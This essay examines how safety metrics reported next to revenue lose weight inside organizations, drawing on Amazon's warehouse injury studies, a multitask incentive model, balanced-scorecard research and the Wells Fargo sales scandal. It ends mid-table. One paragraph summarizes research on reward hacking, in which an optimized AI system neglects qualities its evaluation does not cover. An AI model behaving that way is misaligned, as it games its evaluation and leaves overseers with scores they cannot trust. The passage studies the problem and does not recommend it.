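# What happens to safety metrics reported alongside revenue metrics inside organizations

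## What paired metrics are and why the safety metric tends to lose

Paired metrics are two measures that an organization reports together to the same decision makers. One is commercial, such as revenue, growth or engagement. The other, the *secondary metric*, tracks safety, quality or social harm. Hospitals report death rates next to budgets, banks report complaints next to sales, and AI developers report safety test results next to user growth. The reading notes *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove* (2016) reproduce a passage in which Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, explains the reasoning. People chase whatever their indicators reward, so a manager should pair each indicator with one that tracks its side effect. Someone who tracks stock levels, for example, should also track how often the stock runs out. Grove thought that a rise in shortages would "obviously" make the manager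 act. It probably would, since a shortage loses sales within days, but a rise in injuries is less certain to prompt action because much of the harm falls on someone else.

In Amazon's warehouses, the paired metrics are speed and injuries. In 2020 the company started Project Soteria, a study of what put its workers at risk. The team examined two temporary COVID-19 policies, more time off and a pause in discipline for workers who missed their speed requirements. It concluded that both lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Company leaders refused, citing a possible loss of productivity. This account comes from ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, which summarizes *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff that draws on Amazon documents.

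A secondary metric is *decision-relevant* if a bad reading changes a decision. The test for a pair of metrics is whether this has happened, and whether the change cost money. Soteria's findings fail the test because the leaders had them but declined to pay for the remedy.

The test is hard to apply because it requires knowing why a decision was made. In 2021 another Amazon study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a worker who picks items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose. Amazon never enforced that limit. The committee's staff attributed this to concerns about "customer experience", according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon said a pilot had shown the proposed intervention to be "ineffective" (Carrier Management, 2024). If that is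 right, the leaders dropped a remedy that did not work, and the episode reveals little about how much weight they gave the injury figures. The test can also miss a safety metric that does influence decisions, because people who fear a bad reading may fix the problem beforehand and leave no record of a blocked decision.

### Information, weight and gate

Elderwand's 1,940 movements can illustrate three different uses of a number. As *information*, it appears in a study or on a dashboard, and managers do what they like with it. As a *weight*, it counts toward a combined score, so a good result elsewhere can make up for a bad one. If a site manager's bonus depends 80% on speed and 20% on injuries, with a target of 100 for each, a speed score of 110 and an injury score of 60 average out at 100, and the manager collects the same bonus as a colleague who hit both targets. As a *gate*, the number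 is a minimum standard, and a site where workers exceed 1,940 movements gets no bonus, or no faster shift schedule, however good its speed figures are.

Many pay plans have given safety no weight. Ittner and Larcker (2002), in *Determinants of Performance Measure Choices in Worker Incentive Plans*, analysed 607 plans for non-management workers from surveys in 1991 to 1993. Accounting measures such as profit appeared in 52% of the plans and safety measures in 23%. The sample includes banks and insurers, where few people get hurt at work, so the gap somewhat overstates how much employers neglected safety.

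Experts disagree about whether a weight is enough. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the balanced scorecard (a set of financial and non-financial measures for managers), worried that under a weighted sum a manager could neglect half the goals and still be paid well. They wanted thresholds on all the critical measures, which amounts to a set of gates. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, found no theoretical ground for the worry if the measures together reflect what the owner wants and an enforceable contract can include all of them. Under those conditions, the right weights produce the right effort. Budde also showed that this result does not hold if some measures in a minimal scorecard cannot go into the contract. Safety is likely to be one of those measures, for reasons that the arithmetic below makes clearer.

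### An employee with two tasks

The standard account of the problem is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier economists had mostly asked how to make an employee work harder at one task. Holmström and Milgrom asked what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some better than others. A simplified model with two tasks is enough to show the mechanism.

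An employee puts effort e1 into revenue and e2 into safety. Pay is w1·e1 + w2·e2, so w1 and w2 are the rewards for one more unit of each. Effort is tiring, and its cost to the employee is

½(e1² + e2²) + θ·e1·e2

In the last term, θ (theta) measures how much the two tasks conflict, on a scale from −1 to 1. If θ is positive, work on one task makes work on the other harder, as when a worker in a hurry has to stop and check a harness. If θ is zero, the tasks do not affect each other, and if it is negative, they help each other.

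The employee chooses the efforts that leave the most pay after subtracting the cost. At that point one more unit of either effort earns exactly what it costs:

w1 = e1 + θ·e2

w2 = e2 + θ·e1

The first line gives e1 = w1 − θ·e2. Putting that into the second gives w2 = e2 + θ·w1 − θ²·e2, and therefore

e2 = (w2 − θ·w1) / (1 − θ²)

So when θ is positive, raising the reward for revenue lowers safety effort. Suppose θ is 0.5, the safety reward w2 is 0.6, and the revenue reward w1 is 1. The formula then gives a safety effort of (0.6 − 0.5)/0.75, or about 0.13. If w1 rises to 1.2, safety effort falls to (0.6 − 0.6)/0.75, which is zero. A board member comparing the two pay plans would see the same safety reward of 0.6 in both.

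The extra 0.2 can come from incentives other than a bonus. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) noted that hopes of promotion distort effort much as commissions do. Anything that raises the reward for revenue, growth or savings, or the cost of delay, is *commercial pressure* and acts through w1. Each time this pressure increased w1, the company would have to raise w2 by θ times that increase to keep safety effort unchanged. Here, a 0.2 increase in w1 would require raising w2 from 0.6 to 0.7.

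Starting from a revenue reward of w1 = 1, the company can double this employee's safety effort to 0.27 either by raising the safety reward from 0.6 to 0.7 or by cutting the revenue reward to 0.8. Cutting the revenue reward reduces revenue effort more, but it doesn't require a better measure of safety. Amazon did roughly this during the pandemic when it stopped disciplining workers for slowness.

Santiago's buses provide cleaner evidence about w1. Until 2007, some of the city's drivers were paid per passenger and others earned a fixed wage. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared the two systems on similar routes. Passengers benefited from per-passenger pay because drivers worked to avoid bunching up, which cut waits by 13%, but those drivers also had 67% more accidents per kilometre. Because the pay systems already existed, some of the difference may come from who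 chose which job or which company ran the route. Still, an effect that large is hard to explain away, and it is in the direction that a positive θ predicts.

### What a gate changes

Suppose the company now refuses all pay unless safety effort reaches 0.4. The employee puts 0.4 into safety, since otherwise they earn nothing, and w1 − 0.2 into revenue. The table compares this with using the weights alone, keeping θ at 0.5 and w2 at 0.6.

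| Revenue reward w1 | Safety effort, weights only | Safety effort, gate at 0.4 | Revenue effort, weights only | Revenue effort, gate at 0.4 | Employee's gain if the gate disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.12 |

With a gate, safety effort no longer falls as the revenue reward rises. A larger reward even helps enforce the gate, because an employee who fails it loses more. The gate reduces revenue effort in every row, as a metric that affects decisions should.

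As the last column shows, the stronger the commercial pressure, the more the employee gains if someone waives the gate. A manager whose own bonus depends on revenue has the same motive. The pressure has moved from the daily allocation of effort to where the company sets the gate, who takes the reading, and who may grant an *override*, a decision to go ahead despite a bad reading. It therefore matters a good deal who the people taking the reading report to. A gate also secures only the minimum safety effort. At w1 = 1, the employee would do exactly 0.4 for any safety weight up to 0.8, so adding a modest safety bonus to the gate achieves nothing.

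### When safety is hard to measure

So far the company has seen safety effort perfectly. In practice it sees effort plus luck, and pay that depends on luck is a gamble for which a cautious employee wants compensation. Let B1 and B2 be what a unit of each effort is worth to the company, σ² the variance of the luck in the safety measure, and r the employee's dislike of risk. If the company can count revenue exactly, the formula of Holmström and Milgrom gives these best weights:

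w2 = B2 / (1 + r·σ²)

w1 = B1 − θ·r·σ²·w2

The first line shows that the noisier the safety measure, the less pay should depend on it, as one would expect. The second shows, more surprisingly, that noise in the safety measure is also a reason to pay less for revenue, even though revenue is perfectly visible. Suppose both efforts are worth 1 to the company and θ is again 0.5. Without noise, both weights are 1 and the employee puts 0.67 into each task. With r·σ² at 0.25, the best safety weight drops to 0.8 and the best revenue weight to 0.9, and safety effort falls to 0.47. If the company cuts the safety weight to 0.8 but leaves the revenue weight at 1, which is surely more common, safety effort falls to 0.40.

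The formula holds only while paying for safety is worthwhile. In this example, once r·σ² passes 0.5, the company does best to set the safety weight to zero, return the revenue weight to 1, and accept no safety effort. This is because of a fixed cost that Holmström and Milgrom point out. To get even a little safety effort, the safety reward must first outweigh the incentive to pursue revenue, and a reward that large already exposes the employee to considerable risk. A company can therefore drop safety from its pay plan even when it calculates its own interest correctly. B2 is also only what safety is worth *to the company*. It includes harm to strangers only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for it.

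An employer can also pay no bonuses at all. Holmström and Milgrom observe that home remodelling contracts seldom pay for finishing on time, though delay is easy to measure and infuriates homeowners. Homeowners also want care and courtesy, which a contract can't measure, and a bonus for speed would lead the contractor to neglect them. Paying no bonus works if people do some of the job well without one, which Holmström and Milgrom assume but the model above does not. Employers can also use rules instead of incentive pay. Holmström defends bureaucracy because rules restrain people where rewards would mislead them. A third option is to split the work, giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person on commission and the hard ones to another on a nearly flat wage. That is a fair argument for a separate safety department, but it doesn't settle whether anyone must listen to the department.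 Some work also can't be split. For example, whoever drives a bus also has to decide how fast to take corners.

### Goodhart's law and rare disasters

Besides random noise, a measure can go wrong because people work on the measure itself. Charles Goodhart, for many years chief economic adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). In an example from a Lancaster University teaching dialogue, a government notices that wedding rings and births go together and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. People then marry without rings or have children without marrying. The version most people now quote, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", came later, from Keith Hoskin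 and Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, since plenty of targets do some good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as the measure does, even while the correlation between goal and measure fades. If the goal has three times the variance of an unrelated gap, about three quarters of an extreme score reflects the goal. But they also constructed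 a case in which the gap is heavy-tailed, meaning occasionally huge, and the largest gaps occur with the poorest results. In that case, the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

Injury counts can plausibly behave like that second case. Better equipment and training can reduce a site's injuries somewhat, but making workers afraid to report injuries can reduce the *recorded* number to zero. A manager who picks the sites with the largest improvement may therefore be picking the ones with the most frightened workers. The measurement remedy is *assurance*, a check by someone independent of the people being measured.

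Even an honest metric covers only part of safety. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) applied the Holmström–Milgrom model to AI training, with the evaluation replacing the pay plan. They proved that an optimized system puts too little effort into the qualities its evaluation leaves out, even if it partly shares its designers' goal. The uncovered part grows as the system gets more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way and the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of tools. Under their assumptions, coverage shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation rises as fast as the number of pairs.

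Safety is hardest to measure when the disasters it prevents are rare. Suppose a careful plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has twice that. The careful plant has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless plant has a 98% chance. A clean decade is therefore almost no evidence of care, and even a catastrophe only doubles the odds that the plant was careless. In Holmström's account, the best pay plan rewards results according to how much more likely good work makes them. Under such a plan, a clean decade would earn almost no reward, while revenue provides new results every week.

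Organizations resort to measuring things that happen more often, such as near misses, audit results and overdue repairs, which are easier to count but also easier to dismiss one at a time. Holmström thinks a similar problem contributed to the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP pushed its exploration arm hard for measurable results, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may look almost harmless on any given day.

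### The view that safety pays

Many managers believe instead that safety and profit go together over time, because well-run operations are both safe and productive. Amazon made a similar argument in its reply to the Senate staff. It wrote that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as productivity and speed rose, and it denied that they had.

In the model, this is the case where θ is negative. With θ at −0.5 and the safety weight still at 0.6, safety effort is 1.47 when w1 is 1 and rises to 1.60 when w1 is 1.2. Commercial pressure now increases safety effort, and the employee would do some safety work even if the safety weight were zero. Such jobs surely exist. For example, an hour spent maintaining a machine well prevents both injuries and stoppages.

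But θ describes the employee's costs, while "safety is good for business" is usually a claim about the company's benefits. An accident may well ruin the company, which makes B2 large and gives the owners good reason to want safety, but this doesn't make the harness check any quicker for a worker with forty parcels to go. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, interactions between tasks in the employee's costs enter directly into the formula for the best weights, and interactions in the employer's benefits do not. A company can therefore correctly believe that safety is profitable and still run a pay plan under which its staff neglect it.

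The sign of θ can also depend on the time horizon. Training and maintenance take hours away from output this quarter but may give back more next year. An employee whom the company judges over several years could face a negative θ, while one whom it judges every quarter, or who expects to have moved on by then, could face a positive one. The optimistic view depends heavily on gains that arrive over time, but Holmström and Milgrom thought their model fitted best where the pay period is a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

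We also can't infer the sign of θ from a trend like the one Amazon cites. Injuries can fall while speed rises because the company bought better machines, put more weight on safety in the same years, or recorded a smaller share of its injuries. Better evidence comes from changing the pressure and measuring what happens to injuries. The Soteria team was able to do something close to this during the pandemic, when Amazon stopped disciplining people for being slow, and it concluded that the risk of injury went down.

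## A retail bank that scored its branch managers on more than revenue

In the 1990s a large American retail bank based its branch managers' bonuses on measures of customers, staff and internal controls as well as money. Amazon's leaders, by contrast, were free to set aside the injury studies they received. The bank's plan used Kaplan and Norton's balanced scorecard, which dates from 1992. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer published a study of the plan in 2003, using the name "Global Financial Services" to disguise the bank.

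Kaplan and Norton's scorecard has four groups of measures: financial results, customers, internal processes, and learning and growth, which includes staff skills. In their theory, skilled staff run better processes, better processes please customers, and pleased customers bring in more money later. On this theory, a fall in customer satisfaction warns managers about profit before the accounts do, while they can still act.

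Kaplan and Norton compared the manager to a pilot, who needs several instruments. Meyer, in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), points out that the comparison works only because the instruments give different information. If satisfaction and profit rose and fell together, a bank could measure profit alone. In practice, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated across firms, which is a good reason to track them all. But a bonus is one number, so somebody has to decide how much satisfaction makes up for a given shortfall in profit.

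A bonus formula can leave a non-financial measure with little effect on pay. *The balanced scorecard's missing link to compensation* (Albertsen and Lueg, 2014) describes a Polish consulting firm that gave financial measures 40% of the weight, customers 30%, processes 20% and learning 10%. Its deputy president had basic pay of €234,000 and a target bonus of 45%, or €105,300. The weighted score was 92.08%, which produced a bonus of €96,960. An executive with the same target bonus who failed completely on learning but exactly met every other target would still have received €94,770.

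Kaplan and Norton seem to have had mixed views on tying pay to the scorecard. In 1996 they wrote that companies must connect bonuses to it: "The issue is not whether, but when and how". Yet in an exchange that Meyer quotes, Kaplan says that firms should hesitate and use the measures for several months or even a year until they trust them.

Their theory also fits safety metrics poorly, because it justifies a non-financial measure by the profit it predicts. Ittner and Larcker (2000) recount that Xerox spent millions of dollars on customer surveys before an analysis found no association between satisfaction and financial performance. The company then switched to a measure of customer loyalty that did predict results. That was sensible for a survey, but by the same reasoning a company would drop the injury rate from its scorecard if injuries turned out to cost it little. Meyer exempts measures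 that firms track for regulation, ethics or security, calling them "must-dos". The exemption justifies keeping such measures but doesn't settle how much they should count toward anyone's bonus.

### From a formula to a supervisor's judgement

Global Financial Services used to base bonuses on profit. In 1993, after the bank's financial results worsened, its Western region began using a formula with explicit weights that was supposed to give financial and non-financial performance equal importance. People soon learned how to earn large bonuses without improving the bank's financial results. Management responded by requiring minimum results on certain financial and customer measures for a bonus.

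Managers had to clear each of these hurdles, so good scores elsewhere on the scorecard could not make up for weak revenue. The managers may not all have done something wrong. Some may have manipulated the measures, while others may have done what the formula rewarded and pleased customers in ways that took more than a quarter to show up in the accounts. Either way, the non-financial measures most clearly affected pay during this period, and the bank found the result unacceptable.

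The formula became very hard to explain once the hurdles were added, and the bank gave up fixed weights. The new scorecard for branch managers had six categories. Albertsen and Lueg list three financial measures, two customer measures, seven to eighteen strategy measures, three audit judgements of the branch's controls, and five qualitative assessments each for "people" and "standards", for a total of 25 to 36 items per manager. Supervisors rated performance as below par, at par or above par, and the ratings together determined a quarterly bonus.

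Six categories with three levels each can combine in 729 ways, and the supervisors had no fixed weights for reaching an overall rating. Judging managers carefully this way takes a lot of time. Ittner and Larcker describe an unnamed bank where area directors spent less than a day per quarter evaluating branch managers before the bank adopted multiple measures, and six days per quarter afterward.

### What the supervisors rewarded

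Researchers can estimate weights that nobody has written down. Suppose two branch managers have the same scores on everything except customer satisfaction. If the one with the happier customers usually gets the better rating, then satisfaction has some weight, and the size of the difference indicates how much. A regression makes this kind of comparison across many managers and quarters at once:

overall rating = b1·financial + b2·customer + b3·control + … + everything else

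Each b is the weight that supervisors gave a category in practice, which may differ from the weight they thought they gave it. "Everything else" includes luck, favoritism, and facts the supervisor knew that weren't on the scorecard.

In *Subjectivity and the weighting of performance measures*, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer followed the plan over several years and collected the opinions of the managers scored under it. They tested predictions from economics and psychology about which measures would carry more weight. The table below gives their results as listed in a summary of the article by the accounting professor James Martin.

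| Prediction about the weights | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-financial measures that predict financial results better weigh more | Not supported |
| Financial and non-financial measures differ in weight (theory left the direction open) | Financial measures weighed more |
| Measures with targets weigh more than measures without | Supported |
| Objective measures weigh more than subjective ones | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
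| Measures of results weigh more than measures of what drives them | Supported for financial measures, not for strategy measures |
| External measures weigh more than internal ones | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |

The top row counts against the theory behind the scorecard. Kaplan and Norton wanted non-financial measures because they predict profit, but the supervisors gave no extra weight to the ones that did. Albertsen and Lueg note that customer satisfaction at this bank sometimes had a negative relationship with financial results, perhaps because pleasing the last few unhappy customers costs more than they bring in. A supervisor who had noticed this would have been right to discount satisfaction. But supervisors who were attending to prediction should also have favored the better predictors among the other measures, and there is no sign that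 they did.

The scorecard's closest equivalent to a safety metric was the audit of a branch's controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and misconduct. It depended on an auditor's judgement, as the people and standards categories depended on a supervisor's. If the general preference for hard numbers applied to the audit, it lost weight relative to revenue because it was subjective, largely regardless of how much the bank cared about misconduct.

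Such estimates call for caution because, if almost every branch gets "at par" for its controls, the regression can't detect how supervisors would treat a branch that failed. Meyer finds that performance measures tend to lose their variance as organizations use them, because people improve, people game the measure, or the organization replaces its low scorers. A control rating could therefore seem to have no effect in ordinary quarters, yet a manager could still lose the bonus after a really bad audit.

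The supervisors' use of discretion is harder to excuse. According to Martin's summary of the study, they considered factors that were not on the scorecard, ignored measures that were on it, and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Branch managers complained of favoritism, and one quoted by Albertsen and Lueg wanted "an objective rating where everyone concerned knows what to expect". That is partly a complaint about fairness, but the unpredictability also explains why the scorecard was failing as an incentive. A poor audit can influence what a manager does this quarter only if the manager expects it to count at the end.

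The bank eventually dropped the scorecard from its bonus plan and based bonuses on a revenue formula alone. This solved the problems of favoritism and of explaining the bonus, but in terms of the multitask model, it also set the weight on every other measure to zero. Within a few years, the bank had tried fixed weights, which produced bonuses it didn't want to pay, then gates, which made the plan too complicated, and then discretion, which made it look arbitrary, before settling on revenue as the measure everyone could still agree on.

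### Measures that only one division has

The supervisors at the bank had reasons to care about revenue, so their behavior might simply reflect commercial pressure. But an experiment suggests that evaluators also tend to give little weight to measures that divisions don't share. In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), Lipe and Salterio asked MBA students to play a senior executive and evaluate the managers of two divisions. Some measures appeared on both divisions' scorecards, while others were unique to one division and reflected its strategy. Only the common measures detectably affected the evaluations, even though the students had read the unique ones too.

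In an invented example, a company has a factory and a call centre that both report profit and sales growth. The factory also reports injuries and overdue maintenance, and the call centre has two measures of its own. The factory beats its profit and sales targets by 10% each but misses its two safety targets by 30% each, while the call centre hits all its targets exactly. An evaluator who weights the factory's four measures equally gets an average of −10% and ranks its manager below the call centre's. If the evaluator uses only the common measures, the factory averages +10% and its manager ranks first.

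Evaluators probably favour shared measures because they are easier to compare. Two divisions' profits can be compared directly, but a call centre has no equivalent of a factory's overdue maintenance, so judging that figure requires knowing what a bad one looks like. Safety metrics are especially vulnerable to this bias because hazards differ across an organization, while revenue is measured in dollars everywhere. The student evaluators had no stake in either division's sales, so safety metrics can get too little weight even without commercial pressure.

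The original result has held up fairly well. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, describe their study as one of many to find the bias, and they reduced it by giving evaluators feedback on the importance of using all the measures. But Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, found that evaluators used both kinds of measure.

A reminder of that sort takes little effort but probably wears off. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004), in a paper also called *The balanced scorecard*, tested two remedies that an organization could build into its procedures. One required evaluators to justify their evaluations to a superior. The other was *assurance*, a report by an independent third party on the quality of the scorecard's measures. Either remedy made evaluators rely more on the unique measures. The assurance result suggests that people discount unfamiliar measures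 partly because they doubt the data, which is a problem an organization can address.

Requiring people to justify their evaluations may work differently in a bank than in the experiment. In the experiment, the imaginary superior presumably wants a careful evaluation, so participants try to produce one. A real area director answers to someone with a revenue target, and having to defend a low rating for a branch that sells well may make the director less willing to give it. Whether accountability helps a safety metric therefore depends a good deal on whom the evaluator reports to, and we can't learn about that from the experiment.

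In *The Balanced Scorecard* (2004), Banker, Chang and Pizzini tested whether explaining measures leads evaluators to rely on them more. Evaluators who received detailed information about a division's strategy and how particular measures were linked to it relied more on the linked measures than on the common ones. Those without the information relied more on the common measures. So the neglect of unique measures is not inevitable, and a company that wants its supervisors to use a measure should explain in some detail what it is for.

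This remedy works best for measures that serve the strategy. An executive can explain that quick repairs keep customers and that the division makes its money from customers who stay. That kind of explanation is harder to give for a measure of harm to outsiders, such as pollution from a plant. An honest executive would have to say that the company has decided to limit the harm even where this costs money, and Banker and colleagues didn't test how evaluators respond to that explanation.

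### The case for letting supervisors decide

Global Financial Services had tried a formula and watched people game it, which weakens any argument for formulas based on the bank's experience. Meyer thinks any company that combines its measures faces the same dilemma. People will game a formula, but if the company uses judgement instead, they won't understand how their performance led to their pay.

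The argument for letting supervisors use judgement in setting bonuses is that the numbers are incomplete. A branch may lose customers because a nearby factory has closed, or a manager may hit a satisfaction target by surveying only the friendliest customers. A supervisor who knows these things can adjust the bonus, and the prospect of an adjustment may deter managers from manipulating their scores.

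Chicago Booth Review's *How should we pay employees* reports on a survey of 250 American car dealerships by the economist Michael Gibbs and colleagues, which offers decent evidence that discretionary bonuses can make up for flaws in numerical ones. The discretionary bonuses encouraged long-term investment, rewarded cooperation between departments, and kept sales managers motivated during downturns, when targets were nearly out of reach. Dealerships were also more likely to use discretion where people said the numerical measures were easy to manipulate, as one would expect if owners use it to punish manipulation.

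Other evidence is mixed. In *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, Woods (2008) studied a large internal audit organization that let supervisors adjust its objective measures up or down, and found both benefits and drawbacks in data on 434 measures for 111 audit managers. The accounting researcher Jasmijn Bol comes to a similar view in *When should managers use discretion*, a research overview. Discretion can restore fairness and protect people from bad luck, but it can also weaken incentives and create new inequities, including for employees the original decision did not concern.

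The difference between the dealerships and the bank may come from who had the discretion. A dealership owner pays bonuses out of their own profit and will bear the loss in later years if a sales manager cheats customers today. A supervisor in a large bank spends the bank's money and may have moved to another job by the time the customers leave. The supervisor therefore has less reason than the owner to use discretion to protect long-term profit, and may have a revenue target too.

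Discretion creates a further problem for safety metrics because it hides overrides. If a rule says that a failed audit cancels the bonus, a supervisor who wants to pay it anyway has to ask for an exception, and somebody can later count the exceptions. If the supervisor weighs everything by judgement, paying the bonus despite a failed audit is an ordinary use of the plan, so there is no exception to count. A company could keep discretion and still avoid this by letting supervisors lower a bonus on safety grounds but not raise one when the manager has missed a safety minimum.

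### Whether scorecards improve results

*Does the Balanced Scorecard Improve Performance?*, by DeBusk and Crabtree, reports that 88% of regular scorecard users in a survey of Institute of Management Accountants members believed the scorecard had improved operating performance. It also cites a KPMG consultant's estimate that 70% of scorecards fail. Neither figure is strong evidence, because regular users exclude people who abandoned the scorecard, and the consultant has a different sample and may have a commercial interest.

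*Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) found that firms with a balanced scorecard were more satisfied with their measurement systems, but that the scorecard had almost no association with economic performance. Stock market returns were higher, however, at firms that made more use of a broad set of measures, particularly non-financial ones, than competitors with similar strategies did. The study can't show whether the broader measurement or the higher returns came first, because prosperous firms can afford to measure more. It does suggest that using non-financial measures may be worthwhile even if the scorecard itself adds little.

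Albertsen and Lueg reviewed the field and found 117 empirical studies of scorecards in reputable journals. Only 30 dealt with pay, and only six of those explained in any detail how the organization linked the scorecard to pay. They concluded that the balanced scorecard's usefulness remains unproven. Of the 30 studies, 22 reported that the scorecard was a success, but Albertsen and Lueg suspect that journals prefer success stories and that companies give data more readily to researchers who will make them look good.

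The best test among the six comes from a British plumbing and heating supplier, which introduced a scorecard in one division to see whether it worked. Griffith and Neely (2009) could therefore compare its branches with those of another division. Sales and profit improved, but mainly in branches whose managers had more experience than average. Staff had little money at stake. A green result on a target earned three points, amber one and a half, and red none. A point was worth £1 to a branch worker in 2003, so a red instead of a green cost that worker £3. Even a perfect score added only about 5% to annual pay.

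Only one company in the six detailed studies, the American firm Futura Industries, clearly paid its workers for safety. Its quarterly bonus depended on on-time delivery, the share of products made correctly the first time, and safety together with housekeeping. Albertsen and Lueg count Futura among the successes because plant productivity rose by 20% after the plan began, but that figure doesn't show whether injuries fell.

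## Sales targets and risk reports at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, scored its branch staff on other measures as well as sales. Its sales targets encouraged misconduct, and some employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank kept good records of this misconduct and dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, but it left the targets in place throughout that period.

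The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). A committee of four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and their lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. The directors were partly judging themselves, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they largely ignored the board's role. The report is therefore more reliable on who received which figures than on who deserves the blame.

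### Sales targets and quality minimums

The branches belonged to the Community Bank, a division that Carrie Tolstedt ran from 2007. The division's sales plans were known as "50/50 plans" because its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. A scorecard updated daily showed staff how far they were from their targets. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker could earn $250 for the quarter with about nine qualifying sales a day, $500 with eleven, and $800 with thirteen.

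These sums are small, and employees caught cheating seldom mentioned them. They talked about pressure from managers, some of whom called branches several times a day. Many staff feared for their jobs. In terms of the multitask model, much of the reward for revenue came from outside the bonus plan.

In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank paying its staff on daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". The Community Bank did track quality, mainly through the funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. From 2010, district managers risked a smaller bonus if their funding rate fell below a minimum, which was 85% that year. As in the model, this threshold secured only the minimum. Arizona's regional head told one district manager to keep branches above 87.5%, but also warned of the "opportunity costs"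 of having every account funded.

Staff also faked the quality measures. At one point an account needed $100 to count as funded, so some bankers moved customers' money from one account to another. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts where this may have happened. Other employees entered false phone numbers so the bank's survey callers couldn't reach unhappy customers. In May 2015 Stumpf wrote in the bank's defence that about two thirds of the dismissals were for gaming the monitoring in ways like these. But good customer surveys were one of his reasons for trusting Tolstedt's division, and the false phone numbers made those surveys less reliable.

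### What the figures showed

Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Dismissals and resignations over such cases rose from 61 to 447. The workforce changed a lot in those years, but the rate per employee still nearly tripled for allegations and quadrupled for departures.

Conduct was probably getting worse through 2012, because dismissals rose while the funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The rise in dismissals alone could have reflected better detection, but the funding rate didn't depend on how hard investigators looked. The improvement after 2013 is harder to interpret, because the division eased its targets but also paused its proactive monitoring for a while. Still, the funding rate passed 95% by 2016, so reduced monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole fall in dismissals.

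Nobody had decided in advance how many dismissals would be too many. By 2013 the division was dismissing about 1,000 people a year for sales misconduct, or 1% of its staff. Stumpf took this to mean that 99% were behaving properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales goals under Tolstedt, found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. The same figure alarmed the chief risk officer and the head of human resources when they heard it at a meeting in April 2014. The figure included only the people who got caught, and one major investigation had screened for employees with 50 phone number changes in three months.

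The internal auditors rated the detection of violations "Effective" in December 2013 because the bank was finding violators and firing them. By that reasoning, even a rising number of dismissals could be taken as evidence that detection was working. The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), made a similar mistake. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) faulted OCC examiners for focusing too much on the bank's processes and too little on the information those processes produced.

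Accounts that customers never funded added little to the bank's headline sales figure, the number of products per household. Wells Fargo's directors had consultants recalculate the figure for the end of 2013 without any of these accounts, and it fell from 6.16 to 6.14. One reason is that the bank generally closed such accounts within 90 days. The division's leaders tolerated them because they feared that a crackdown would also reduce good sales. Several witnesses recalled Raphaelson's view that it was acceptable to open ten poor accounts to get one good one.

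### Where each warning stopped

The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary, "dotted-line" relationship with the central risk staff. The division's head of human resources also reported to Tolstedt. Michael Loughlin, the company's chief risk officer, could take a problem to the chief executive or the board but couldn't order a division to change anything.

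The investigators who produced the dismissal figures were more independent, and the directors found no sign that anyone had pressured them to drop cases. Wells Fargo so had a fairly reliable count of the employees it caught. Tolstedt's division had considerable control over who saw the count and almost complete control over the response.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
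| 2004 | Investigators reported that staff felt they had to cheat to meet their goals, and suggested reducing or ending the goals | The chief auditor, an employment lawyer and Community Bank managers | A task force left it out of its memo to Tolstedt that December |
| 2010 | 700 whistleblower complaints about gaming | OCC examiners, who raised them with Tolstedt | The OCC did not establish the causes |
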